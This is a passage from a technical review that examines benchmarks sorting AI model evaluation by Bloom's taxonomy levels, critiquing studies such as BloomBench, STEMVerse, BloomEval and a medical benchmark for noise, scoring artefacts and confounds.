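Higher levels are not consistently harder, but testing them may still help to compare models. Two models with similar scores on recall might get clearly different scores on judgement. Higher levels might also rank models differently, which would reveal a difference that the overall score doesn't show. One can happen without the other, since harder questions of the same kind can widen the gaps between models without changing their order.

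### How far apart models are at each level

BloomBench, a benchmark from June 2026, tests models that can take a picture as part of the question. Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench*, describe 7,747 multiple-choice questions, each about one image and each in both English and Arabic. The questions cover 106 types of task:

| Level | Items | Examples of tasks |
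|---|---|---|
| Remember | 2,948 | Naming an animal, a colour or a traffic sign |
| Understand | 1,592 | Recognising several objects and their attributes together, reading an emotion |
| Apply | 499 | Using a formula or a design principle, interpreting "not" |
| Analyze | 1,431 | Reading a chart, finding an object with an unusual shape |
| Evaluate | 592 | Judging image quality or safety, checking for objects that are not in the picture |
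| Create | 685 | Choosing the best caption, poem ending or experiment |

Gemini 2.5 Pro invented scenes for each task type and search terms to find matching images on the web. It then wrote an open question and an answer for each image. Next, a model turned these into questions with four options, including a wrong answer designed to be tempting, and translated them into Arabic. Gemini 3 Pro checked 969 of the questions and flagged 15 as faulty. Human reviewers confirmed those 15 errors and found no others.

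At the Create level, a model picks one of four finished works, which is really an Evaluate task. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "discriminative creativity" and argue that a model needs this judgement before it can create well. That may be true, but it doesn't support their conclusion that models struggle with creative synthesis.

To find out what existing tests leave out, BloomBench used Gemini 3 Flash to sort 1,080 questions from MMMU, a well-known collection of exam-style questions with images, into the same task types. Gemini put 717 of them (66.4 per cent) under Analyze and only 11 (about 1 per cent) under Evaluate and Create combined. Forty-five task types had no questions, and 94 questions fitted none of the types. The shortage of questions at the highest levels matches what the surveys of text benchmarks found for Create. The figure for Analyze is less certain because 344 of the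 717 questions are mathematics problems. BloomBench puts "math reasoning" under Analyze but "applying a mathematical formula" under Apply, and many problems could fit either. If all 344 belonged under Apply, Analyze's share would fall to 35 per cent.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested eight models: Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), two Gemma 4 models (26 and 31 billion), Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion each) and GPT-4o mini. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. All eight models are small or inexpensive, and all are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

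The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores at each level, in percentage points. The last column gives the best model's odds of a right answer divided by the worst model's.

| Level | English, all eight | English, without Gemma 3 4B | Arabic, without Gemma 3 4B | Ratio of odds, English, without Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 11 | 9 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Understand | 5 | 4 | 7 | 1.7 |
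| Apply | 15 | 10 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Analyze | 9 | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Evaluate | 17 | 7 | 14 | 2.2 |
| Create | 12 | 11 | 15 | 2.0 |

Evaluate seems to separate the eight models best, but mostly because the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, scored 76 per cent while the others scored between 86 and 93. Without it, the range at Evaluate falls to 7 points, while the range at Create stays at 11. Gemma's weakest Evaluate tasks were checking for invented objects (62 per cent), noticing conflicts within a scene (63) and judging image quality (67). Poor visual perception can cause a model to fail at these tasks even if its judgement is sound.

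With Gemma 3 4B excluded, the best model has about twice the worst model's odds of success at every level. The gap in percentage points varies mainly because scores at some levels are closer to 100 per cent, where the same odds ratio produces a smaller gap. Understand has the smallest gap because all the models score highly on it.

The Arabic scores lead to the same conclusion. The questions and their levels are the same, but the range of scores is wider at all six levels and doubles at Evaluate. Translation made the questions harder for most of the models, which was enough to spread out their scores. Anyone who only wants to separate these models could therefore translate the easy questions instead of writing new ones at a higher level.

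Chance also widens the ranges, especially at levels with few items. If eight equally good models each answered a different set of questions, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 5 points at Apply and 2 at Remember. The real models all answered the same questions, which reduces this effect, but a difference of a few points between the ranges at Apply and Create could still be due to chance.

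The order of the models changes only slightly from level to level. Gemma 4 31B comes first or joint first at every level except Understand, where it is one point behind three others. In the one clear reversal, Qwen2-VL beats Gemma 4 26B by 2 points at Understand but loses to it by 10 at Create. This 12-point swing is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even though it is one of many possible comparisons. An overall score would show only that Gemma 4 26B is ahead by 2 points.

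This could mean that Gemma 4 26B has better creative judgement, or that its preferences are similar to Gemini's. Gemini wrote the captions and poem endings that count as correct, and Google makes both models. Create questions with human-written answers would help separate these explanations.

The Create score also depends on the mix of tasks. For the six models with published task scores, accuracy ranged from 84 to 95 per cent on designing an experiment, but from 53 to 74 per cent on meme captions. A benchmark with more meme captioning and less experiment design would have given the same models lower Create scores.

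### Scoring the options by likelihood

The scores so far come from the models' written replies, in which a program looks for a letter from A to D. Abootorabi and colleagues also scored seven of the models without letting them reply. (GPT-4o mini does not provide the necessary probabilities.) They calculated how likely each model considered the text of each option and counted the likeliest option as its answer. For an option of k tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, the score is

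score = (1/k) × Σ log P(token j | image, question, earlier tokens)

Dividing by k is meant to stop long options from losing just because they contain more tokens. The two methods give very different rankings for the English questions:

| Model | Written reply | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.898 | 0.430 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.883 | 0.336 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.876 | 0.347 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.869 | 0.654 |
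| Gemma 3 12B | 0.867 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.854 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.796 | 0.609 |

Gemma 3 27B drops from second place to last, and Gemma 3 4B rises from last to second. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the Gemma 3 models depend more on surface patterns, while the Qwen models are more internally consistent. They think a fault in the scoring method is unlikely to explain the changes, because the changes are much larger for some models than for others.

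The scores at the Remember level make this hard to believe. When scored by likelihood, Gemma 3 27B gets 14 per cent of these questions right, while random guessing would get 25 per cent. It gets 3 per cent on questions about signs of the zodiac, although it answers 89 per cent of the same questions correctly in writing. A model with shallow knowledge should do a little better than guessing. A score this far below chance means the model systematically ranks wrong options above the right one, so the method is probably measuring some property of the options other than their truth.

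Answer length is a plausible explanation. Suppose the right answer is "zebra", a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.10. A wrong option, "a small horse with stripes", has five tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The whole phrase is about forty times less likely than "zebra", but its average log probability is −1.2, compared with −2.3 for "zebra", so the method selects the wrong option. The later words in a phrase are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average. This would lower scores most at Remember if the right answers there are often a single name.

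This kind of fault can easily affect models differently. Training a model to hold conversations changes how likely it is to begin a reply with a bare phrase, and developers do this training differently. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that larger size and heavier training may improve a model's answers while making its probabilities less informative. Their experiment with Spanish also shows that likelihood scores depend on more than understanding. On a sample of 908 questions, Qwen2.5-VL's written accuracy was 2 points lower in Spanish than in English, while its likelihood score was 8 points lower.

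The scoring method also changes the level profile. In English, all seven models score lowest at Remember when scored by likelihood, but none does when scored on written answers. Abootorabi and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak factual recall caused by how developers train models. The scoring method could be the cause instead. To test this, they could compare the probabilities of the letters A to D after showing the model all four options, or use options of equal length, and see whether the low scores disappear.

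### Models with the same recall

The medical benchmark of Zhou and colleagues gives a better view of what higher levels add, because it covers many more models. Its three levels follow the training of a doctor. At the lowest level, which corresponds to medical school, models answer 3,611 multiple-choice exam questions. The middle level stands for a clinical internship and turns each exam question into six new items, two of each kind:

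- A statement is true or false.
- A proposed answer is right or wrong, and if it is wrong, the model has to choose the right one.
- The right answer is or is not among the options.

At the top level, which represents hospital residency, the model orders tests for a real patient and then makes a diagnosis, under the scoring rule described earlier. The models come from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, GPT and DeepSeek), and those with a published size range from 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion. All date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the scores of eight of them after correction for guessing, with the two sources of exam questions averaged:

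| Model | Exam questions | Reworked questions | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62 | 39 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65 | 45 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 49 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 42 | 19 |
| o3-mini | 81 | 65 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 66 | 27 |

Models' scores fall, or at least do not rise, with each higher level. Four doctors who answered a sample of 100 questions also did worse as the level rose. They got 69, 54 and 24 per cent right at the three levels, and they rated the higher levels as harder. The decline is therefore not a sign of a weakness specific to language models.

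The models' scores are closer together at the higher levels. Among the 30 models in the main comparison, which leaves out the last two rows, the best and worst are about 65 points apart on the exam questions, 48 on the reworked questions and 19 on the patient records. The scoring rule partly explains the narrow range on the patient records. DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed 54 per cent of the patients correctly and Llama 3 70B 38 per cent, but Llama 3 ordered more of the relevant tests. Combining the two measures reduced the 16-point difference to about one point.

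Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model's size matters more at higher levels. For Llama 3 this holds at the middle level, where the large version scores 28 points higher than the small one on the reworked questions, compared with 24 points on the exam questions at the lowest level. For Qwen2.5 it depends on how the gain is measured. In points, the gain falls slightly, from 21 on the exam questions to 19 on the reworked ones. As a ratio, which is the comparison Zhou and colleagues use, it rises from 1.5 to 1.7. In odds, it is a factor of 2.3 at both levels. At the top level, the gap in points shrinks for both families.

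They also advise that models with around 10 billion parameters are generally sufficient for simple medical questions, but their figures do not really support this. Qwen2.5 7B scored 21 points below the larger model in its family on those questions, a large gap for anyone who needs a correct answer.

A better way to find out whether size matters in its own right is to compare models of different sizes that do equally well at the lowest level. The published results happen to include five that scored between 37 and 39 on the exam questions:

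| Model | Parameters | Exam questions | Reworked questions | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 39 | 23 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 38 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 38 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 39 | 17 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 37 | 19 | 5.2 |

Size does not explain the differences between models at the higher levels. The smallest of the five models did best on the reworked questions, and the largest came in the middle on both higher levels. The fivefold gap on more than 2,000 patient records is too large to be sampling error, so the higher-level scores reveal differences that the exam questions miss. The ranking also changes between the two higher levels, with Llama 3 8B last on the reworked questions and first on the patient records.

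DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering, are another such pair. They score within about a point of each other on the exam questions and the reworked questions, but R1 leads by 11 points on the patient records, the top level. Someone choosing a model to assist with diagnosis would miss this difference if they looked only at the lower levels.

It is less clear what the extra information is. The patient task takes several turns, and the model has to request tests in a usable form, read the results and decide when to stop. A model with the necessary medical knowledge can still do badly because it orders too few tests or does not follow the procedure. Separate scores for tests ordered and diagnoses made would help explain the gap between R1 and o3-mini, but the published breakdown covers only other models.

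The middle-level scores are broken down by kind of question. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are almost level on the exam questions, but GPT-4o leads by 7 points on the reworked ones. Most of this lead comes from the items that ask whether the right answer is among the options, where GPT-4o scored 22 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 6. On the other two kinds, GPT-4o averaged 63 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 61. A score of 6 after correction means about 53 per cent right on a yes-or-no question. Half of these items have the right answer among the options, so a model that always answered yes would get 50 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 may have answered as if one of the options had to be correct, as exam questions train people to do. That would be a much narrower weakness than poor application of medical knowledge.

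Reasoning models gained most at the middle level, where R1 scored 23 points more than DeepSeek-V3, compared with 10 on the exam questions and 7 on the patient records. Eight medical models, built by training general models further on medical material, mostly beat the originals on exam questions and reworked questions, by up to 15 per cent. They did not improve significantly on the patient records, and some did worse. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that such training does little for reasoning about real cases. But the training could also have made the models worse at following a procedure over several turns. Giving them the complete test results and asking only for a diagnosis would show whether their medical reasoning had improved.

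### When the pattern reverses between subjects

If a level measures one kind of thinking, a model that is weak at that level should show that weakness in more than one subject. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, February 2026) made this comparison possible by sorting 20,374 existing questions by both subject and level. The questions cover 27 fields within mathematics (8,094 questions), physics (5,585), chemistry (5,043) and biology (1,652). GPT-4o assigned the labels, and graduate students checked a tenth of them. Agreement ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, though the study does not name the measure.

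They tested 16 Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models and half with further training to follow instructions. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the 16 at four of the levels:

| Subject | Remember | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21–86% | 13–79% | 6–54% | 33–80% |
| Physics | 18–53% | 8–29% | 15–39% | 13–56% |
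| Chemistry | 15–49% | 7–27% | 14–37% | 20–70% |
| Biology | 10–42% | 3–37% | 34–61% | 61–83% |

Every model did better at Apply than at Analyze in mathematics, but worse in the other three subjects. A general weakness in analysis cannot produce both results, so the gap must depend on something else about the questions.

Li and colleagues attribute the drop in mathematics to a "logic-symbolic collapse", in which models can use formulas but fail to break down a chain of reasoning. The sources of the questions suggest a simpler reason. The mathematics set combines school word problems from GSM8K with competition and olympiad problems. Word problems probably make up much of Apply, and competition problems much of Analyze. If so, the models did worse at Analyze because competition problems are much harder than school word problems. Comparing the two levels within a single source would test this.

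In biology, all 16 models scored higher at both Analyze and Evaluate than at Remember, so it is an exception to the paper's conclusion that scores fall at higher levels in all the subjects.

The Evaluate column contains very little information about the models because it covers so few questions. The study does not list the number of questions in each cell, but it can be estimated from the scores. In chemistry, every Evaluate score is a multiple of 10 per cent, so there are probably ten questions. The same reasoning gives about 15 in mathematics, 16 in physics and 18 in biology. At Create, every biology score is either 0 or 100 per cent, as it would be with a single question. The 50-point range at Evaluate in chemistry could be due to chance, since the scores of 16 equally good models would spread over roughly 55 points if each model answered a different set of ten questions.

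Some of the study's other findings have the same problem. Li and colleagues describe an "Instruction-Tuning Paradox", in which training a model to follow instructions weakens its reasoning. Their main example is mathematical analysis, where the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 66.7 per cent and the instruction-trained version 33.3. All 16 scores in that field are multiples of a third, so the models probably answered only three questions, and the two versions differ by one correct answer. The Apply set in mathematics is larger and so offers better evidence. The base version of Qwen3 14B leads by 6 points on that set, but the instruction-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model also leads by 6.

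A larger model does not always score higher either. At Apply in mathematics, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 69 per cent, while the version with 14 billion scored 46 per cent. A fault in the format or marking of the larger model's answers seems more likely than a real gap of that size in school mathematics. If so, the fault could distort the model's whole profile.

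Scoring each subject separately at each level is a good idea, because a low overall score at Analyze could come from weak analysis or from weak knowledge of physics. But it takes many more questions than scoring by level alone. Four subjects and six levels make 24 combinations, and even with 100 questions in each, the 95 per cent interval extends up to 10 points on either side of a score.

### Training a model on one group of levels

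Comparing existing models can't show why their profiles differ, because they differ in so many other ways. An experiment can change one thing at a time. Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the 23 benchmarks into levels, also trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on different groups of questions and then tested each copy at all six levels:

| Training questions | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
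|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.761 | 0.675 | 0.765 |
| Higher-level only | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.722 | 0.787 |
| Lower-level only | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.678 | 0.753 |
| All levels | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.785 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.746 |

Training on higher-level questions raised Analyze scores by 5.5 points and Evaluate by 4.7, while Remember rose by 1.5 and Understand fell by 1.5. Training on lower-level questions raised Understand by 1.8 points, the largest gain among the lower levels, but also raised Analyze by 2.1. If training improved a single ability, scores should rise at every level, except where they are already near the ceiling. The uneven gains from training on higher-level questions are therefore some evidence that those questions require something different.

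The evidence is weak, however. The experiment used one model, and the published results don't include error bars, repeated runs or the number of test questions. If the two copies answered different questions, a rise of 5.5 points at Analyze would be about one standard error with 100 questions and about two with 500. The standard error is probably smaller if both copies answered the same questions.

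Training on all six levels together also had a puzzling result. It lowered the average score across the levels from 0.770 to 0.735, while training on only the higher levels raised it to 0.793 and training on only the lower levels raised it to 0.774. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixing different kinds of questions adds noise. But poorly chosen training settings, a different amount of data or one unlucky run could also have lowered the average. Several runs with equal amounts of data would help rule these out.

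A model can also learn the style of the questions without learning to think better. Language models wrote some of the material, and the published examples of training and test questions look alike. One Evaluate question asks how to assess the accuracy of Newton's laws in modern mechanics. The correct option is that they work for everyday objects at low speeds but less well at very high speeds or small scales. It is much longer than the other three, one of which is that the laws are completely outdated. A model that learned to choose the longest and most careful option would do better on such questions without improving its judgement. A test with questions by different writers and options of equal length would show whether the gains are real.

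### One ability or several

Noise accounts for much of the spread at the top of STEMVerse and could account for Zhang and colleagues' training results. It can't explain the differences on patient records in the medical study or the clearest reversal in BloomBench.

A single general ability explains a surprising amount of the rest. Suppose each model has one ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. A standard formula from educational testing then gives the chance of a right answer:

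P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If all items discriminate equally well, the ratio of two models' odds of answering correctly is the same on every item, however hard the item is. BloomBench results roughly fit this pattern when the smallest model is excluded. In such cases, a higher level works like any other set of harder questions.

If each model has only one θ, the formula implies that two models should rank in the same order at every level, apart from chance. Qwen2-VL and Gemma 4 26B swap places between levels, as do several of the medical models with equal exam scores, so something besides general ability must affect the scores. It could be a separate ability to analyse or judge, but in the clearest cases the tasks also differ in format, from spotting a missing answer to ordering tests over several turns. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) argues more generally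 that success on a benchmark does not show whether the capability behind it is stable or carries over to other tasks.

Larger models usually do better at every level, so size mostly affects higher-level scores through general ability. Among the five medical models with equal exam scores, the larger ones showed no sign of an additional advantage at the higher levels, but five models from different families are too few to rule one out.

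Researchers could separate these explanations by fitting two versions of the formula to the same answers, one with a single θ for each model and one with a separate θ for each model at each level. The second version will always fit those answers at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust. A fair comparison would hide some answers during fitting and test which version predicts them better. Both versions would also need to account for subject and answer format, or a difference between multiple choice and free text could be mistaken for a difference between levels.

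Estimating how six abilities relate to one another takes item-by-item results from dozens of models. Eight are too few, especially when three are different sizes of the same Gemma model. Every level would also need several question formats, for example both multiple-choice and free-text questions at Remember and at Evaluate. In the medical study each level has its own format, so no statistical method could separate the effect of level from the effect of format.

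A simpler check works for a single benchmark. Researchers can randomly split each level's items in half, then predict each model's score on the second half of the Evaluate items from its overall score on the other levels. If adding its score on the first half of the Evaluate items makes the prediction more accurate, Evaluate measures something the other levels don't. If it doesn't, the Evaluate score may be too noisy to use, or the level may measure nothing extra. A level with ten items would probably fail this check even if it tested a separate ability.

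Most of these results come from outdated models, and the pattern may differ for stronger ones. Running this check on current models would show whether a level score adds information beyond their overall score.

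## Assigning levels to a model's reasoning steps

All the level scores so far depend on a label attached to the question. That label is a prediction of how a solver will reach the answer, but Bloom's committee knew that one solver may remember an answer that another works out. Many language models now write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and researchers can label those steps instead.

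A reasoning trace might show which level a model used when its answer alone does not. If a model gets the speed camera question right and its trace begins "this is the classic case of regression to the mean", it probably remembered the textbook example.

### BloomEval's rules for labelling steps

Duan and colleagues, who sorted the mathematics problems in *BloomEval* by level, also split solutions into steps and gave each step a level of its own. A list of verbs connects the wording of a step to a level. For example, "recall" points to Remember, "calculate" to Apply, "deduce" to Analyze and "verify" to Evaluate. Three rules settle unclear cases:

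- A step that mixes several operations gets the highest level among them. Recalling a formula and calculating with it counts as Apply.
- The purpose of an operation matters more than its wording. Writing 3 × 3 = 9 is Remember, because it is automatic, while 23 × 45 is Apply. A conclusion that follows from earlier steps without any calculation is Analyze.
- Only a step that moves the solution forward can get a higher level. A restatement gets the lowest level that fits.

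The second rule conflicts with the examples that accompany the verb list. The rule classifies substituting a number to see whether it solves an equation as Understand, but the examples put "Verify x = 3 satisfies the equation" under Evaluate, three levels higher.

Duan and colleagues then compare the levels of the steps with the level the problem requires, and look for three faults. In a hierarchy break, the solution never reaches the required level. In a hierarchy jump, it skips a level, for instance going straight from Understand to Analyze. In overthinking, it uses operations or knowledge above the required level.

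Take the question "Is n² + n even for every positive whole number n? Give a reason", and suppose that it requires Analyze:

| Solution | Levels of the steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers are multiples of 2. The question is about every n, so a few examples are not enough. Factorising gives n(n + 1). One of two neighbouring numbers is even, therefore so is their product. | Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze | No fault |
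| For n = 1, 2 and 3 the results are 2, 6 and 12, so yes. | Understand | Hierarchy break |
| This is a number times the next one. One of them is even, therefore so is the product. | Understand, Analyze | Hierarchy jump |
| Construct and prove a general rule for the product of any k neighbouring numbers, then set k = 2. | Up to Create | Overthinking |

All four solutions end in "yes", so marking only the answer would not distinguish them. The second is bad mathematics, because three examples don't prove the claim for every n. The third is a complete proof, and many mathematicians would prefer it to the first.

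The conflict over substitution also affects how the second solution's fault is classified. A labeller who treats its three calculations as checks and follows the verb list will label them Evaluate. The solution then goes above Analyze, and its fault changes from a break to overthinking.

Duan and colleagues also apply the terms loosely. In their case study, models have to prove that non-crossing diagonals can divide any convex polygon into triangles, a task labelled Create. DeepSeek-R1 goes through all six levels. Grok-3 skips Apply and still gets the proof right. Kimi k1.5 turns to minimising the length of the diagonals, which Duan and colleagues call overthinking. No step can exceed Create, the highest level, so "overthinking" here must mean an unnecessary digression.

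The reference solutions move up Bloom's levels in order because the instructions for writing them required it, so they are not evidence that good solutions do this. Duan and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Madaus, Woods and Nuttall for support, but that study found that the links between levels depended heavily on general ability.

### Skipped levels and right answers

Duan and colleagues looked for these faults with the same 14 models and 1,000 problems that they used to test whether models could name a problem's level. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the percentage of solutions with each fault, separately for right and wrong answers:

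| Model | Breaks, right | Breaks, wrong | Jumps, right | Jumps, wrong | Overthinking, right | Overthinking, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 8.8 | 33.7 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 25.2 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 22.8 |
| o1-mini | 8.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 26.8 |
| o3 | 9.3 | 38.2 | 21.5 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 23.1 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 15.8 | 41.7 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 35.2 |
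| Range for all 14 | 6.7–15.8 | 25.2–43.6 | 5.2–24.5 | 7.2–14.2 | 6.1–12.1 | 21.9–35.2 |

In every model, breaks and overthinking are much more common with wrong answers. For breaks, this link partly follows from the definition, because a solution that stops halfway usually gives a wrong answer and also stops below the required level. Wrong answers are probably also more common on higher-level problems, where there are more levels to reach, while a break is impossible on a Remember problem.

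Jumps, by contrast, are more common with right answers in seven of the nine models that Duan and colleagues class as reasoning models, and in all five of the others. Some of these differences are tiny, such as 14.5 against 13.8 per cent for Claude 3.7. The 15-point difference for o1-mini would be more than three standard errors whether the model got 100 or 900 of the 1,000 problems right.

One possible explanation is that a solution that breaks off early has fewer chances to skip a level. If no solution can have both faults, Grok-3 jumps in 20 per cent of its unbroken solutions with right answers and 21 per cent of those with wrong ones, so the difference disappears. By the same calculation, jumps are more common with right answers in only three models (DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3) instead of 12. But a solution can have both faults, so this probably overcorrects. Even so, o1-mini jumps twice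 as often when it is right (27 per cent against 13).

These results suggest that a jump often reflects something other than faulty reasoning, such as the model skipping a routine calculation that it does not need to write down. If jumps came from faulty reasoning, they should be more common with wrong answers.

Duan and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that using an advanced method on an elementary problem can show mathematical maturity, but reply that they measure whether a solution follows a logical order that a reader can trace, not how ingenious it is. A jump can make a solution harder to check even when the answer is right.

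That is reasonable to expect from a tutor, whose pupils may need the missing step. But it treats a jump as a fault of presentation, which is a weaker claim than the paper's statement that correct answers often come from "cognitively flawed or opaque reasoning paths". Duan and colleagues are more lenient elsewhere, suggesting that models that did not mention detailed concepts from the reference solution had used the knowledge without stating it. A model that skips the Apply step could likewise have carried it out without writing it down.

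Nobody measured how well readers followed the solutions, so it is also unknown whether jumps harm traceability. Researchers could test this by planting errors in solutions with and without jumps and comparing how many errors readers find in each.

### What happens when the instructions change

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues gave 400 higher-level problems to Grok-3 with four sets of instructions. The full version included the verb list, the rules and a template whose first steps are headed Remember, Understand and Apply. Three mathematicians looked for faults in the solutions and recorded a fault if at least two agreed.

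| Instructions | Breaks | Jumps | Overthinking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 28.4% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 71.2% |
| Without the rules for splitting and labelling steps | 42.5% | 32.3% | 21.5% | 68.5% |
| Without the verb list | 45.5% | 35.3% | 24.8% | 61.4% |
| Only "solve the problem step by step" | 49.0% | 45.3% | 28.5% | 55.2% |

The fall in jumps is unsurprising, because a template with a heading for each level leads a model to skip fewer levels. The last row is closest to how people normally use a model, and nearly half the solutions in that row contain a jump, so skipping a level seems to be a common way of writing mathematics.

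Accuracy rose by 16 points from the first row to the last, almost five standard errors, so the full instructions probably helped. But they also made Grok-3 write smaller and more explicit steps, which could improve its answers regardless of the order of the levels. A fifth set of instructions that asked for equally small steps without mentioning levels would separate the two effects. The scoring may also have affected the result, since many higher-level problems ask for a proof or a design, and Duan and colleagues do not explain how they scored these.

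### The full working of seven models

The solutions in *BloomEval*'s examples are tidy texts of about six steps. For some models nothing else was available, because, as *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) points out, developers of closed models hide the raw reasoning. The August 2026 study *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* instead used models whose full working is public. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model, one trained to reason at length before answering.)

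The seven models are DeepSeek-R1, three smaller models trained on R1's output, two Qwen3 models and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. They solved 3,138 problems from GSM8K, GSM-hard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers) and MATH500, which contains competition problems. Llama 3.3 then divided each trace into steps and labelled them. It started a new step whenever the kind of thinking changed, so a step could be half a sentence or several sentences. In a problem about a mechanic's income, for example, planning to work out each day separately is Analyze, 6 × 60 = 360 is Apply, and "let me double-check my calculations" begins an Evaluate step.

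Two people independently labelled 1,633 of these steps. Their kappa was 0.89 with each other and about 0.91 or 0.92 with Llama, far higher than the agreement Huber and Niklaus found for whole tasks. A step may be easier to label than a task because the labeller can see what the model wrote and does not have to guess how it will solve the problem. Llama had already split the text into steps before either person labelled them, so the kappas do not measure whether it split the text in the right places. One of the researchers inspected the splits in 50 traces by eye.

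Apply was the most common level in six of the seven models:

| Level | Share of steps, range for the seven models |
|---|---|
| Remember | 9–28% |
| Understand | 18–24% |
| Apply | 27–44% |
| Analyze | 10–14% |
| Evaluate | 9–26% |
| Create | under 1% |

These shares describe what the models wrote, not what they are good at. Phi-4-reasoning had the largest share of Remember steps, at 28 per cent, while no other model exceeded 14 per cent. Its share was high because it kept repeating its answer and planned format near the end of its traces, and the labellers were told to count restatements as Remember.

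In most models the steps also follow a typical order. Remember and Understand are most common in the first fifth of a trace, Apply dominates the middle, and Evaluate rises towards the end. The researchers say this order mirrors Bloom's hierarchy, although nobody told the models to follow it. Analyze is an exception. It comes after Apply in the hierarchy but peaks before it, between 5 and 20 per cent of the way through a trace, because a solver usually breaks a problem into parts before calculating. By *BloomEval*'s standard, a trace that went from Understand to Analyze and then to Apply might count as a jump, even though it contained every level.

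The mix of levels changes with the task. On MATH500, Analyze accounts for 18 to 20 per cent of steps through much of the trace, while on GSM8K its share declines early. The models do more analysing and interpreting on a test of whether informal arguments are valid, and they hardly use Apply on a test of adjective order. Step profiles are therefore comparable only between models that worked on the same problems.

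The final solutions that the models present to the user are quite different from their working. Evaluate makes up 19 per cent of the steps in the working but only 5 per cent of those in the final solutions, where Remember and Apply together make up 73 per cent. A level missing from a final solution may well have been present in the working, so some of the jumps that Duan and colleagues counted for o1-mini could be the result of editing.

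The study also tested whether the levels help predict which answers are right. It used 9,132 traces, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each combination of model and collection. A statistical model received the length of each trace, the share of each level, and how often each level followed each of the others. Given one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, it rated the right one higher 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent when it received length alone.

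The gain is real but small. Adding the levels raised the statistical model's accuracy in classifying traces as right or wrong from 62.3 to 63.1 per cent. Length was the strongest single predictor, and longer traces were more often wrong. Among the levels, a move from Apply to Evaluate, as when a model checks a result it has just calculated, was the best sign that a trace was right. Moving back and forth between Analyze and Evaluate suggested that it was wrong.

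These results do not show that checking causes right answers. A hard problem can lengthen the trace, lead the model to repeat itself and cause it to fail, and balancing by collection does not remove differences in difficulty within a collection. A better test would have each model attempt the same problem many times and compare its successful and failed attempts.

### Telling a model which level to use

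The same three researchers had earlier used the levels in a third way, as instructions. In *BloomWise* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2024), a model receives the same problem up to six times, each time at a different level. The first prompt places it "at the Remembering level" and asks it to recall relevant facts and similar problems. Later prompts ask it to use a known procedure, judge different approaches or invent a new one. The process stops when the model gives the same answer at two neighbouring levels. In a second version, the model answers at all six levels, and its most common answer becomes the final one.

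In one problem, Raymond was born six years before Samantha, who is now 31, and he had a son at 23. The model has to work out how many years ago the son was born. At the Remember prompt, it subtracted six from Samantha's age and made Raymond 25. At Understand and Apply, it correctly made him 37, which puts the birth 14 years ago, and the process stopped. Although the mistake happened at the Remember prompt, the model had misread who was older rather than failed to remember something.

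The level scores in this study are therefore scores for prompts. For a later revision, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues ran all six prompts on 3,890 problems with four models, all now out of date. GPT-4o-mini got between 79.2 and 80.7 per cent right at every level. Gemma 3 27B got between 79.7 and 83.3 per cent right at five levels but only 57.7 per cent at Understand, which they suggest may indicate a critical weakness in comprehension. But the model solved most of the same problems with the other prompts, which it could hardly have done without understanding them. The Understand prompt may have distracted it, or a program may have failed to find the final number in its longer explanations.

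They also read the lower scores at Evaluate and Create as evidence that models find these skills difficult, but the problems were the same at every level. Asking for a novel approach to a school arithmetic problem gives a model more chances to make mistakes without measuring whether it can create something when a task requires it.

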